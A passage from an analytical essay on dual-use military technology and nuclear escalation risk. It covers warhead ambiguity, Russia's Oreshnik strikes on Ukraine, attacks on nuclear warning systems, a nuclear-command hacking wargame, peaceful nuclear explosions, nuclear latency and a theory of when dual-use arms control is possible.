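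In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt. According to Acton, this mistake contributed to an American nuclear alert, which may have led the Soviet Union to begin one of its own. How much the mistake contributed is unclear, because the alert was also partly a response to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had just warned President Nixon that he might send troops to the region unilaterally. Still, the episode fits the pattern that worries Acton most, in which one side takes a precaution because of a mistake and the other side responds to the precaution.

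Ambiguity also makes it harder to send a deliberate signal. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers around the Korean peninsula as a show of conventional strength. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994 and was later modified so that it could not carry nuclear weapons, but North Korean state media called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". State media may have believed this or just found it useful to say. It may be worse for a nuclear warning to be mistaken for a conventional one, because a government that sees no reaction may conclude that its opponent has ignored the warning, and follow with something more drastic.

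### Conventional and low-yield Tridents

The best-known dispute about ambiguity after launch began in 2006, when the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on a few Trident submarine missiles. The change would have let a president hit a distant target, such as a missile that an enemy was preparing to fire, within about an hour. Each submarine would have carried two of these missiles alongside its nuclear ones. Members of Congress worried that Russian officers who detected a launch would be unable to tell whether the missile was nuclear or conventional, and Congress refused to pay for deployment.

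Optimists say that Russia would have no rational reason to respond at once, because a handful of missiles could not destroy its ability to retaliate. Pessimists answer that Russian leaders might mistake a small strike for the start of a large one, and that even a slight chance of that is too great a risk. Acton calls the debate rancorous and static, and there is almost no evidence that could help resolve it. The closest thing to a test came in 1995, when Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a Trident missile. Analysts still disagree about how serious the incident was. It happened in peacetime, and little is known about what Russian leaders were thinking.

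The W76-2, the low-yield Trident warhead, raised a similar question in 2018. The warhead is certainly nuclear, but an adversary would not know how large it is or how many more are coming. The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that Russia could not tell a Trident with one small warhead from a Trident with several large ones. Its leaders might not wait for the explosion to find out, and a strike meant to be limited could then provoke an unlimited reply.

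Austin Long, a nuclear strategist, replied in the same magazine that Russian radars might not reveal a warhead's yield but could count missiles. He argued that a single Trident could not disarm Russia whatever it carried, so Russian leaders would lose little by waiting.

Long's reply seems right about the physical threat to Russia's arsenal, but it is less reassuring about what a frightened leader would infer. A single missile could also be aimed at the leadership, or be meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. The disagreement therefore depends on how strongly a single missile suggests a limited strike, and on what Russian leaders expected before they saw it.

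### How routine use changes the estimate

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine an earlier expectation with new evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of the deployments of some missile involve nuclear warheads. Analysts have also noticed an indicator, perhaps a particular kind of guard vehicle, that appears in 80 per cent of nuclear deployments and 20 per cent of conventional ones. In a thousand deployments, 100 are nuclear and 80 of those show the indicator. The other 900 are conventional, and 180 of those show it. The chance that a deployment with the indicator is nuclear is:

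80 / (80 + 180) = 31%

Now suppose that the owner has used the missile so often with conventional warheads that only 1 per cent of deployments are nuclear. A thousand deployments include 10 nuclear ones, of which 8 show the indicator, and 990 conventional ones, of which 198 show it:

8 / (8 + 198) = 4%

The analysts have seen the same indicator and interpreted it correctly both times. What changed is the prior, their estimate before they saw it.

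If a government goes on alert whenever the estimate passes 25 per cent, the 10 per cent prior leads to 260 alerts in a thousand deployments. Of those alerts, 180 are false, and the government misses 20 of the 100 nuclear deployments. With the 1 per cent prior, it never goes on alert, so it has no false alarms but misses every nuclear deployment. To get back to an estimate of 31 per cent with the lower prior, the analysts would need an indicator about 44 times as common in nuclear deployments as in conventional ones, instead of four times.

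An estimate of 4 per cent is sound if the prior of 1 per cent is correct. The danger is that analysts learn the prior in one situation and apply it in another. An attacker can encourage this mistake deliberately. Acton describes how, before the attack on Hiroshima, small groups of B-29s flew over Japan at high altitude without escort, partly to accustom the defenders to the sight. Earlier raids had come in large formations at low altitude. Any air defenders near Hiroshima on 6 August presumably took the *Enola Gay* for another conventional bomber, although they had little reason to suspect anything else, since Japan did not know that the bomb existed.

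Habit has less effect on leaders who act on very small probabilities. A leader who puts forces on alert at a probability of 3 per cent would do so in both of the cases above. If Acton is right that leaders usually assume the worst, their caution offsets some of the effect of routine use and brings back the false alarms.

### Oreshnik and the war in Ukraine

In its war against Ukraine, Russia routinely fires dual-capable missiles with conventional warheads. These include the Iskander-M, a short-range ballistic missile, and the air-launched Kinzhal, which President Putin has described as able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russian plant producing Iskander missile parts, military says*, President Zelensky counted 165 Russian missiles of all types in one week of November 2026. None of Russia's missiles in this war has carried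 a nuclear warhead, so an analyst who saw another Iskander heading for Kharkiv would have good reason to initially put the probability that it was nuclear far below 1 per cent.

The Oreshnik is a harder case because it is new, rare and built for longer ranges. A Pentagon spokesperson described it as an experimental missile based on the RS-26, which Russia had developed as an intercontinental weapon. Russia first fired one in November 2024, at an aerospace plant in Dnipro. In *The Oreshnik IRBM*, a podcast recorded the next day, Lewis and Stein (2024) thought this was probably the first use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile in combat. Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the missile fired at Dnipro carried six warheads, each holding six inert darts instead of explosives. Russia notified the United States shortly before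 the launch through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction channels.

The second strike hit the Lviv region, near the Polish border, on 8 January 2026. It is unclear whether Russia gave notice that time. Politis' *Τι σημαίνει η επίθεση με Oreshnik*, a Greek-language account of Reuters reporting, quotes a Ukrainian official who thought the warheads were probably inert again. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, told Reuters that Russia was using the missile mainly to send a message, not necessarily to cause destruction.

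On 23 May 2026 Zelensky warned that Russia was preparing another Oreshnik launch, and the American embassy in Kyiv warned of a large air attack within a day. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine, U.S. Embassy Warn of Possible Major Russian Airstrike* (2026) noted that the Russian army had held three days of nuclear drills the week before. Russia struck overnight. Putin later said that Russia had fired two missiles, one at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, and one at the Donetsk region. He described the launches as tests and said that drones had gone to measure the results.

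In September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* that a member of the Russian parliament's defence committee was threatening a fourth strike.

No government seems to have mistaken any of these launches for a nuclear attack, even days after a nuclear exercise. That fits the idea that repeated conventional use makes a launch seem less likely to be nuclear, but other things also helped. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have launched a nuclear reply even if it had mistaken a strike for a nuclear one. The United States knew about the first launch in advance and evidently had good intelligence about the third. Three strikes alone are also too few to establish a pattern. Even if half of all Oreshnik strikes were nuclear, three in a row would be conventional one time in eight. Confidence that these strikes were conventional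 must have come mostly from the political situation and from years of experience with other missiles.

Advance notice is a useful but imperfect indicator. RFE/RL's Russian-language *СМИ* relays media reports that Russia had warned the United States of a possible Oreshnik launch before 14 June 2026. No fourth strike on Ukraine seems to have followed, since Mukhina still counted three in September. Notice can therefore be given without a launch following, and a government planning a nuclear attack could send a false notice. The launch site also provides little evidence. UNN's *Those involved in the launches of the "Oreshnik"* reports that Russia fires the missile from Kapustin Yar, a range it has used for testing since the 1940s and now also uses for combat.

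Repeated use has also weakened the Oreshnik as a threat. Digi24's *Cum a ajuns mult temuta „armă-minune” a lui Putin „teroarea barăcilor”*, a Romanian summary of an analysis by The Insider, reports that the missile is losing its psychological effect and that its use has not deterred Ukraine from striking deeper into Russia. Repeated use means fewer false alarms, but if Russia one day prepared an Oreshnik launch as a serious nuclear warning, Western governments might take it for another test.

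A war between Russia and NATO would remove most of the conditions that made the Ukrainian launches safe. Long War Journal suggests that Russia could use conventional missiles of this class for sudden strikes on aircraft parked at NATO bases. Russia announced in December 2025 that an Oreshnik battalion had begun duty in Belarus. Russia would be very unlikely to give notice of a surprise attack, so NATO would have minutes to decide whether to assume the missiles were non-nuclear, as they had been in Ukraine.

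### Shared command and warning systems

Entanglement can cause escalation even when everyone knows which warheads are nuclear. The standard example is the attack on early-warning satellites described earlier. Acton argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack American early-warning systems in a conventional war, and gives several reasons why the United States might then escalate. The oldest is crisis instability, in this case caused by fear of losing the means to order a nuclear strike.

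Acton adds "misinterpreted warning", in which Washington believes that the enemy is blinding it to prepare for a nuclear strike. Even if Washington did not fear for the survival of its own weapons, it might threaten nuclear use to deter the attack it expects, and frighten the enemy in turn.

His other addition, the "damage-limitation window", depends on an American plan to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before they were fired, if nuclear war seemed unavoidable. The United States would need its sensors and communications to carry out the plan. As the enemy destroyed these in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they were losing their chance to limit the damage, and act while they still could. Acton later added a preface saying that he does not expect the plan to work against Russia or China. The risk comes from leaders who are unwilling to give it up and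 may not understand how likely it is to fail.

A government that finds an intruder on a military computer network may also mistake espionage for the beginning of an attack, because a spy who wants to read messages may gain the same access as an attacker who wants to shut the network down. If the network serves both nuclear and conventional forces, the intruder may not even have been looking for nuclear secrets.

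### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

An experiment can partly test whether this kind of fear pushes people towards nuclear use. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run at places including the Naval War College, MIT and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

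Some teams had a cyber exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, which the researchers called a vulnerability. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. Each team then wrote a response plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and the players answered a survey about their reasons.

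| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario: nuclear alert | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| First scenario: nuclear use | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second scenario: nuclear use | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to put their forces on alert. They should have been the most dangerous teams if fear of losing control led teams to strike first. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of the players in these teams thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and in the second 48 per cent did. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

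The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that described an effort to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its nuclear command, and 19 combined the cyberattack with other means such as air strikes or special forces. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own attack is more dangerous than fear of an enemy attack.

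The numbers behind the nuclear-use figures are small. Only 9 per cent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. Groups averaged about 29 teams, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is roughly three teams and could easily be due to chance. The difference in alerts in the first scenario could be too. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be due to chance. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of nine nuclear-using teams all being in the half that had one would be about 1 in 500.

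Teams in the game had no live opponent, so nobody could misread their moves or respond to them. Players with a vulnerability knew that their command system could be attacked, but they never saw an attack begin. The result is therefore good evidence that people do not panic when they learn of a weakness, but weaker evidence about what they would do during an attack. The exploit also targeted nuclear command deliberately, whereas entanglement mostly concerns damage the attacker did not intend. Like SIGNAL, the game provides little evidence about the true level of risk.

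Some teams reacted to the vulnerability in ways that worry the researchers. They gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or proposed automating the decision, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had attacked only the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour so. Such a policy makes a cyberattack less tempting, but a computer fault or a spy's mistake could then start a nuclear war. The table would not show this danger because it concerns what might happen later.

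The network's design may matter as much as the temperament of its users. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. The wargame study recommends spreading functions over more nodes with more links between them. This would make an attacker less sure of success, and in the game the teams that were sure of success took the greatest risks.

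### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has carried out attacks of the kind that entanglement theorists worry about. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later it attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Both radars belong to the network that would warn Moscow of a nuclear missile attack. Ukrainian officials said Ukraine attacked the radars because they also monitored its military activity. An American official told the Washington Post that the United States was concerned about the strikes and did not think the sites were supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia's published nuclear policy already listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation among the possible grounds for nuclear use.

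On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack long-range bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia. The bombers included Tu-95s, which Russia uses to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine and which are also part of its nuclear forces. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about twenty were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. Russia responded with heavy conventional bombardment.

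Such attacks have continued. Defence24's *Ukraine has hit Russian refineries and an airport. More successful deep-strike attacks* reports Ukrainian claims to have hit three MiG-31s in November 2026 at Savasleyka, an airfield where these jets take off carrying Kinzhal missiles. The plant Ukraine struck on 1 December makes propellant for the Iskander-M. Ukraine's special forces say it has also developed fuel for the Topol-M, an intercontinental nuclear missile.

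These episodes are strong evidence that an attack on a nuclear system does not automatically lead to nuclear war. Russia lost part of its warning network and several strategic bombers but did not use nuclear weapons. The episodes are weaker evidence about a war with the United States. Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike, so Russian leaders had little reason to see the attack on the radars as preparation for one. The rest of Russia's nuclear force, most of it on land-based missiles and submarines, also remained. Russian leaders would have more reason to see an identical attack as preparation for a nuclear strike if it came from a country with hundreds of nuclear missiles at sea.

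### The case against the danger

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory of dangerous entanglement altogether. They argue that it depends on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state whose nuclear weapons are under threat must fire them or lose them. In their view, a leader in that position has better choices than starting a nuclear war that would probably destroy the country, such as dispersing the remaining weapons, responding with conventional force, or waiting.

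The wargame supports them here, since the teams with only a vulnerability became more cautious. Their argument is also persuasive for a conventional missile that Russia detects in flight, for much the same reason that Long gives in reply to Narang. But it does not cover every route to escalation. The American invasion plan of 1962 was dangerous because nobody knew that some of the Cuban missiles were nuclear, and that danger did not depend on anyone feeling pressure to use weapons before losing them. In 1973 the false positive was followed by an alert, which is the kind of milder option that Kroenig and Massa expect a sensible government to choose, but Acton is concerned with what the other side does after such a step.

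Kroenig and Massa also argue that dual-capable weapons can prevent wars. An attacker who cannot tell which aircraft or missiles are nuclear does not know how many targets a disarming strike would have to hit. Leaders might also decide that attacking dual-capable systems is too risky. China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, but the areas where they would deploy may overlap. Acton suggests that China may want an enemy to worry that strikes on conventional missiles would destroy nuclear ones by accident.

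This benefit is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case. Entanglement deters an attack only if the attacker believes it might lead to nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa advise the United States to plan strikes on its enemies' dual-capable weapons "without undue fear" of inadvertent nuclear escalation. If American leaders took that advice, Chinese entanglement would no longer deter them. Both claims can be true only if leaders greatly overestimate a small danger, and explaining the error to them would then remove the deterrent.

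### What a record without disaster can prove

Their remaining argument is that states have often used dual-capable weapons in conventional wars, and have attacked other states' dual-capable weapons, without setting off a nuclear war. Ukraine's attacks have since added more examples.

How much this proves depends on how many of the cases were real tests, in which a nuclear-armed state could have misread a conventional act and replied with a nuclear one. Thousands of Iskander missiles fired at Ukraine provide almost no evidence of how a nuclear-armed target would respond, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. There is no agreed list of real tests, but suppose for illustration that there have been twenty, each with the same chance of ending in nuclear use.

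| Chance of nuclear use in each case | Chance of no nuclear use in 20 cases | Chance of at least one in the next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 99% |
| 1% | 82% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% |

Twenty cases without nuclear use are fairly good evidence against a 10 per cent risk in each case. They barely help to decide between a risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, because a clean record is likely either way. Over the next fifty cases, however, a 1 per cent risk would mean a roughly two-in-five chance of nuclear use, compared with one in twenty for a 0.1 per cent risk. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 cases without nuclear use, and there have been far fewer conflicts of this kind.

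An accidental nuclear war of this sort requires a mistake and then a decision to use nuclear weapons because of it. The cases from 1948 onwards show that governments often misjudge, or risk misjudging, which weapons are nuclear. That no such war has happened must therefore owe much to what leaders did after their mistakes, or to luck in what the mistakes were about. Kroenig and Massa can fairly take this as a sign that leaders are harder to panic into using nuclear weapons than the theory suggests.

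But the record comes from a period when governments often acted as though the danger were real. Russia notified Washington before it first fired the Oreshnik, Congress turned down the conventional Trident, and American officials objected when Ukraine hit the warning radars. If governments came to treat strikes on dual-capable forces as ordinary conventional operations, the past record would not show how much risk they were taking.

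## Civilian programmes that can be turned into weapons

Warhead ambiguity and entanglement mostly cause problems between states that already have nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons can come close to having one through civilian work that its treaties permit. The closer that work brings it to a weapon, the less it has left to do if it later decides to build one, and the less time other states have to notice.

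### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Nuclear explosives built for civilian use are the most extreme case, because the device and the weapon are almost the same object. The US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find industrial uses for nuclear explosives, and put it under its division of military application. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) reports that the project set off 35 explosives in 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet Union had a larger programme. *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) lists 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, covering 13 applications such as hollowing out salt deposits to store gas condensate. Most of the Soviet devices had yields between 2 and 20 kilotons, a range that includes the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

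Plowshare achieved little. It never dug its planned harbour in Alaska, where a nearby Inupiat community organised against it, and studies of a new canal across Central America suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Attempts to free natural gas from rock cost more than $80 million, but the gas was radioactive and the companies involved never sold any. In 1976 a government energy official described public attitudes to the technique as "downright hostile".

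Schelling worried that civilian nuclear explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosives, and at least one senior figure in the Plowshare programme may have hoped they would. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls a 1964 briefing at which the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory confided that Plowshare's real purpose was not economic but to make the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could more easily release them in wartime. This is one man's memory of a conversation sixty years earlier, and it doesn't show that Plowshare had the intended effect. American opinion of the project seems to have become less favourable.

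Peaceful nuclear explosions gave states without nuclear weapons a respectable reason to build a nuclear device. This became a problem in the 1960s during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Brazil wanted to keep the right to develop its own peaceful explosives, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. In a diplomatic record from the Wilson Center (1967), Mexico's representative, Castañeda, disagreed, arguing that letting a country develop such a device meant giving it the possibility of a bomb.

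Mexico proposed giving states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without the devices themselves. Its amendment, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, would have let these states request explosions through international bodies, without discrimination and at the lowest possible charge. Article V of the NPT contained a similar provision, while the treaty barred those states from making nuclear explosives of any kind. No state ever received the service, and Gilinsky quotes the historian William Burr, who calls the article "virtually a dead letter" because American policy treated all nuclear explosives as weapons.

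India refused to sign the NPT, and on 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada (Atomic Archive, *The Peaceful Explosion*). Canada had supplied it for peaceful purposes only, and the United States had put the same condition on the reactor's heavy water. Abraham and Ramana argue that the label was an attempt to reconcile the test with these promises, since setting off a peaceful device is not inherently different from setting off a weapon. Raja Ramanna, who led the development team, gave up the distinction in 1997, saying, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now" (quoted in Nuclear Weapon Archive, *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2001).

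The first nuclear device India tested was not a deliverable weapon, and India did not test again or declare itself a nuclear-armed state until 1998. The civilian label helped India show that it could make a bomb, but India decided to build an arsenal separately and much later.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1974 to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty opened for signature* describes. If peaceful nuclear explosions had remained unlimited, either side could have tested a larger weapon and called it peaceful. Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, had already told Henry Kissinger that the two issues were "closely interrelated", in a memorandum published in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. In 1976 a companion treaty applied the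 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions. World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban them altogether, but it has not entered into force.

### Latency and warning time

Most civilian nuclear programmes are further from a weapon than India's was in 1974. Latency is a country's ability to build its first weapon quickly from an existing nuclear programme. It is low in countries that only run power reactors on imported fuel, and much higher in those that enrich their own uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel.

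For other states, what matters is how the time needed for conversion compares with the time they need to detect it:

time left to respond = conversion time − detection time

If conversion takes 52 weeks and detection takes 4, other states have 48 weeks to negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force. If conversion takes 3 weeks, they detect it a week after the weapon is finished.

The Obama administration said the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

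Inspections help only if they are frequent enough. Suppose that inspectors visit every 12 weeks and never miss a conversion in progress. A government that wants to cheat will start as soon as they leave. If conversion takes 52 weeks, the next visit leaves 40 weeks to respond. If conversion takes 3 weeks, the weapon is ready 9 weeks before the inspectors return. To guarantee 2 weeks of warning in that case, inspectors would have to visit every week.

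Short conversion times also push rivals to act on weaker evidence. A government that needs ten weeks to organise a response to a three-week conversion has to begin seven weeks before the conversion starts. At that point it can judge only the other state's capabilities, because that state has not yet done anything wrong and may never intend to.

How soon a weapons programme is detected depends partly on whether anyone is looking for it. India's nuclear test surprised American intelligence agencies partly because they had not been watching for one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). There had been a hint in the spring of 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India grew suspicious because Ramanna would not let him into India's main nuclear research centre to run an experiment that the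 Indian authorities had approved.

### From offence and defence to military and civilian

A state that arms to protect itself may frighten its neighbours into arming too, and end up no safer. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that this "security dilemma" eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A country that fortifies its border protects itself without threatening anyone, because fortifications cannot be used to invade. An aggressor has to buy something else, and its neighbours can take that as a warning. If the same tanks serve for attack and defence, the peaceful state and the aggressor buy the same things, so their neighbours cannot tell them apart and have to prepare for an attack from either.

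Tristan Volpe, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, extended the argument from offence and defence to military and civilian use. He argues that a new technology affects the security dilemma over nuclear programmes only if it makes a weapon easier to build. If it does, its effect depends on whether outsiders can still tell an energy programme from a weapons programme. If they cannot, even a genuine investment in nuclear power looks like a step towards a bomb.

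Volpe's example is industrial 3D printing. A printer that makes reactor parts can switch to weapon parts without the special tools that might reveal an ordinary factory's purpose, and its digital designs are easy to send across a border. But such machines can also record everything they make, and inspectors with access to those records might learn more than they could by walking through a conventional workshop. The technology could therefore make weapons easier to build while also helping a state show that its energy programme is peaceful. Or it might make no difference, since states have long been able to make the important parts with fairly basic tools.

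### When rivals can agree on limits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) developed this idea into a theory of arms control. Their theory starts from the problem that any treaty on a dual-use technology, meaning one with both military and civilian uses, must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the parties become less secure.

How much states need to reveal under a treaty depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the military and civilian versions of a technology look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to go inside a factory, because permitted and forbidden work look the same in satellite photographs.

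How much a state can safely reveal to inspectors depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. An inspector checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the country makes all its drones, where they are vulnerable, and some commercial secrets. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns a lot about the nuclear programme but little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

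An agreement is possible when:

monitoring needed to catch cheating ≤ monitoring each side can tolerate

Low distinguishability raises the left-hand side, and high integration lowers the right-hand side. This gives four combinations.

Since about 1970, long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish from civilian rockets and have had few uses. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

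Warships are also easy to recognise, but navies use them for many purposes, and the shipyards that build them hold many other secrets. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections. Heavy guns and armour were visible enough for each country's own intelligence services to check the others.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let international inspectors into their civilian plants. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any risk to their country's armed forces. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was exposed in the early 1990s, many states accepted stricter inspections, though these did not extend to ordinary military bases.

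Since the 1970s, satellites have been widely used by both armed forces and the civilian economy, and their military and civilian uses have been hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. American officials thought that only inspections could verify a ban, but that inspections would reveal too much about systems their armed forces and economy relied on. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

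Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some technologies changed category over time, so the coding produced 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Arms control record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
| High | High | 16 | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Low | Low | 6 | Agreements in three, none in three |
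| Low | High | 5 | One agreement, without verification |

Besides satellites, the dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology, and they expect artificial intelligence to join them.

### Politics and exceptions

The totals alone are weak evidence about the effect of integration. Among technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states reached agreements in three of six cases where integration was low and one of five where it was high. If integration made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in three. The figures also concern treaties, so they indicate how hard a technology is to control, but not whether it makes war or nuclear use more likely.

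Vaynman and Volpe rightly left out semiconductors, electricity and industrial machinery, which would have made the dead zone look worse. All three are widely used, their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and no treaty limits them. But few governments ever wanted such a treaty, so counting these technologies as failures of arms control would have exaggerated technology's effect on it.

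The histories of the negotiations are better evidence, because they allow comparisons between talks held under similar political conditions. The anti-satellite talks had already stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although their failure is usually blamed on the collapse in superpower relations that followed it. In June of that year, the same two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles. In the late 1980s, they accepted elaborate inspections of missiles but could not agree on how to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Poor relations cannot easily explain why the missile talks succeeded and the anti-satellite talks failed.

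But they may have valued the two agreements differently. A government that does not want a treaty can always say it is impossible to verify. President Reagan announced a large missile-defence programme in 1983, which a broad ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted. The comparison between the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the agreements of the 1970s has a similar weakness. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets in those years, but the Soviet Union was also catching up with the American arsenal, and satellite surveillance was improving.

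The exceptions show the theory's weaknesses more clearly. Chemical and biological weapons are coded the same way because both are hard to distinguish from civilian products, armed forces use both in only a few specialised ways, and the industries behind them reach into much of the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

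Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the value of commercial secrets. The chemical industry was mature, used to government inspectors, and had relatively little left to hide, whereas biotechnology companies had valuable discoveries to protect and fought inspections. This is plausible, but it means the outcome cannot be predicted from the codes alone. They grouped chemical weapons with nuclear technology, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone, after studying what had worried each industry. That makes it harder for either case to count against the theory.

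States also signed the biological treaty, even though it was in the dead zone. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. States can therefore reach an agreement in the dead zone if one side does not think it needs to check whether the other is complying.

Powerful states can force weaker ones to accept intrusive inspections. Germany tolerated inspections by the victors of the First World War because it had lost. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and the inspectors struggled to tell the two apart. One firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

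The theory also cannot explain why states facing the same technology make different choices. West Germany accepted the NPT's inspections, but India rejected the treaty. According to the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. Even if the technology may determine what kind of agreement is workable, whether a state wants one still depends on politics.

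### Latency as a deterrent

Latency may also discourage attacks on the state that has it. A rival might hesitate to start a war if the victim could build a nuclear weapon before the war ended, or if the attack would persuade the victim to build one afterwards. The latent state gets some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without testing a weapon, breaking a treaty or giving its neighbours as strong a reason to build their own. If that protection is enough, latency may reduce the number of nuclear-armed states.

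Japan is the usual example of nuclear latency, meaning that it could build a bomb but never has. It can enrich uranium and has a large stock of separated plutonium. None of its nuclear-armed neighbours has attacked it, but the United States is committed to defending it, so its safety provides little evidence about whether latency alone deters attack.

A latent deterrent works only if it survives long enough to be turned into an actual weapon. A state that needs three weeks to build a weapon gains nothing from this ability in a war if its enemy destroys the necessary plants on the first day. Enrichment plants are large, fixed and hard to replace, so they can give an enemy a reason to strike first, like bombers crowded onto a few airfields. A shorter conversion time makes the deterrent more useful if the plants survive, but also gives rivals a stronger reason to attack before conversion begins.

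In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran's latency, which was greater than that of almost any other country without nuclear weapons, did not prevent the attacks. American intelligence agencies had said in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon. Israel argued that waiting was too dangerous, and short conversion times would lead a worried rival to that conclusion. This one case does not show that latency never deters, since nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected.

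Openness about a nuclear programme may reassure other governments. Vaynman and Volpe find that West Germany benefited from letting the Soviet Union see its programme during the Cold War, because inspections showed that it was not secretly building a bomb and so gave the Soviets less reason to attack. Iran restricted inspectors' access from 2021, which made it harder for other governments to know how much warning they would have.

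## Telling civilian from military uses of general-purpose AI

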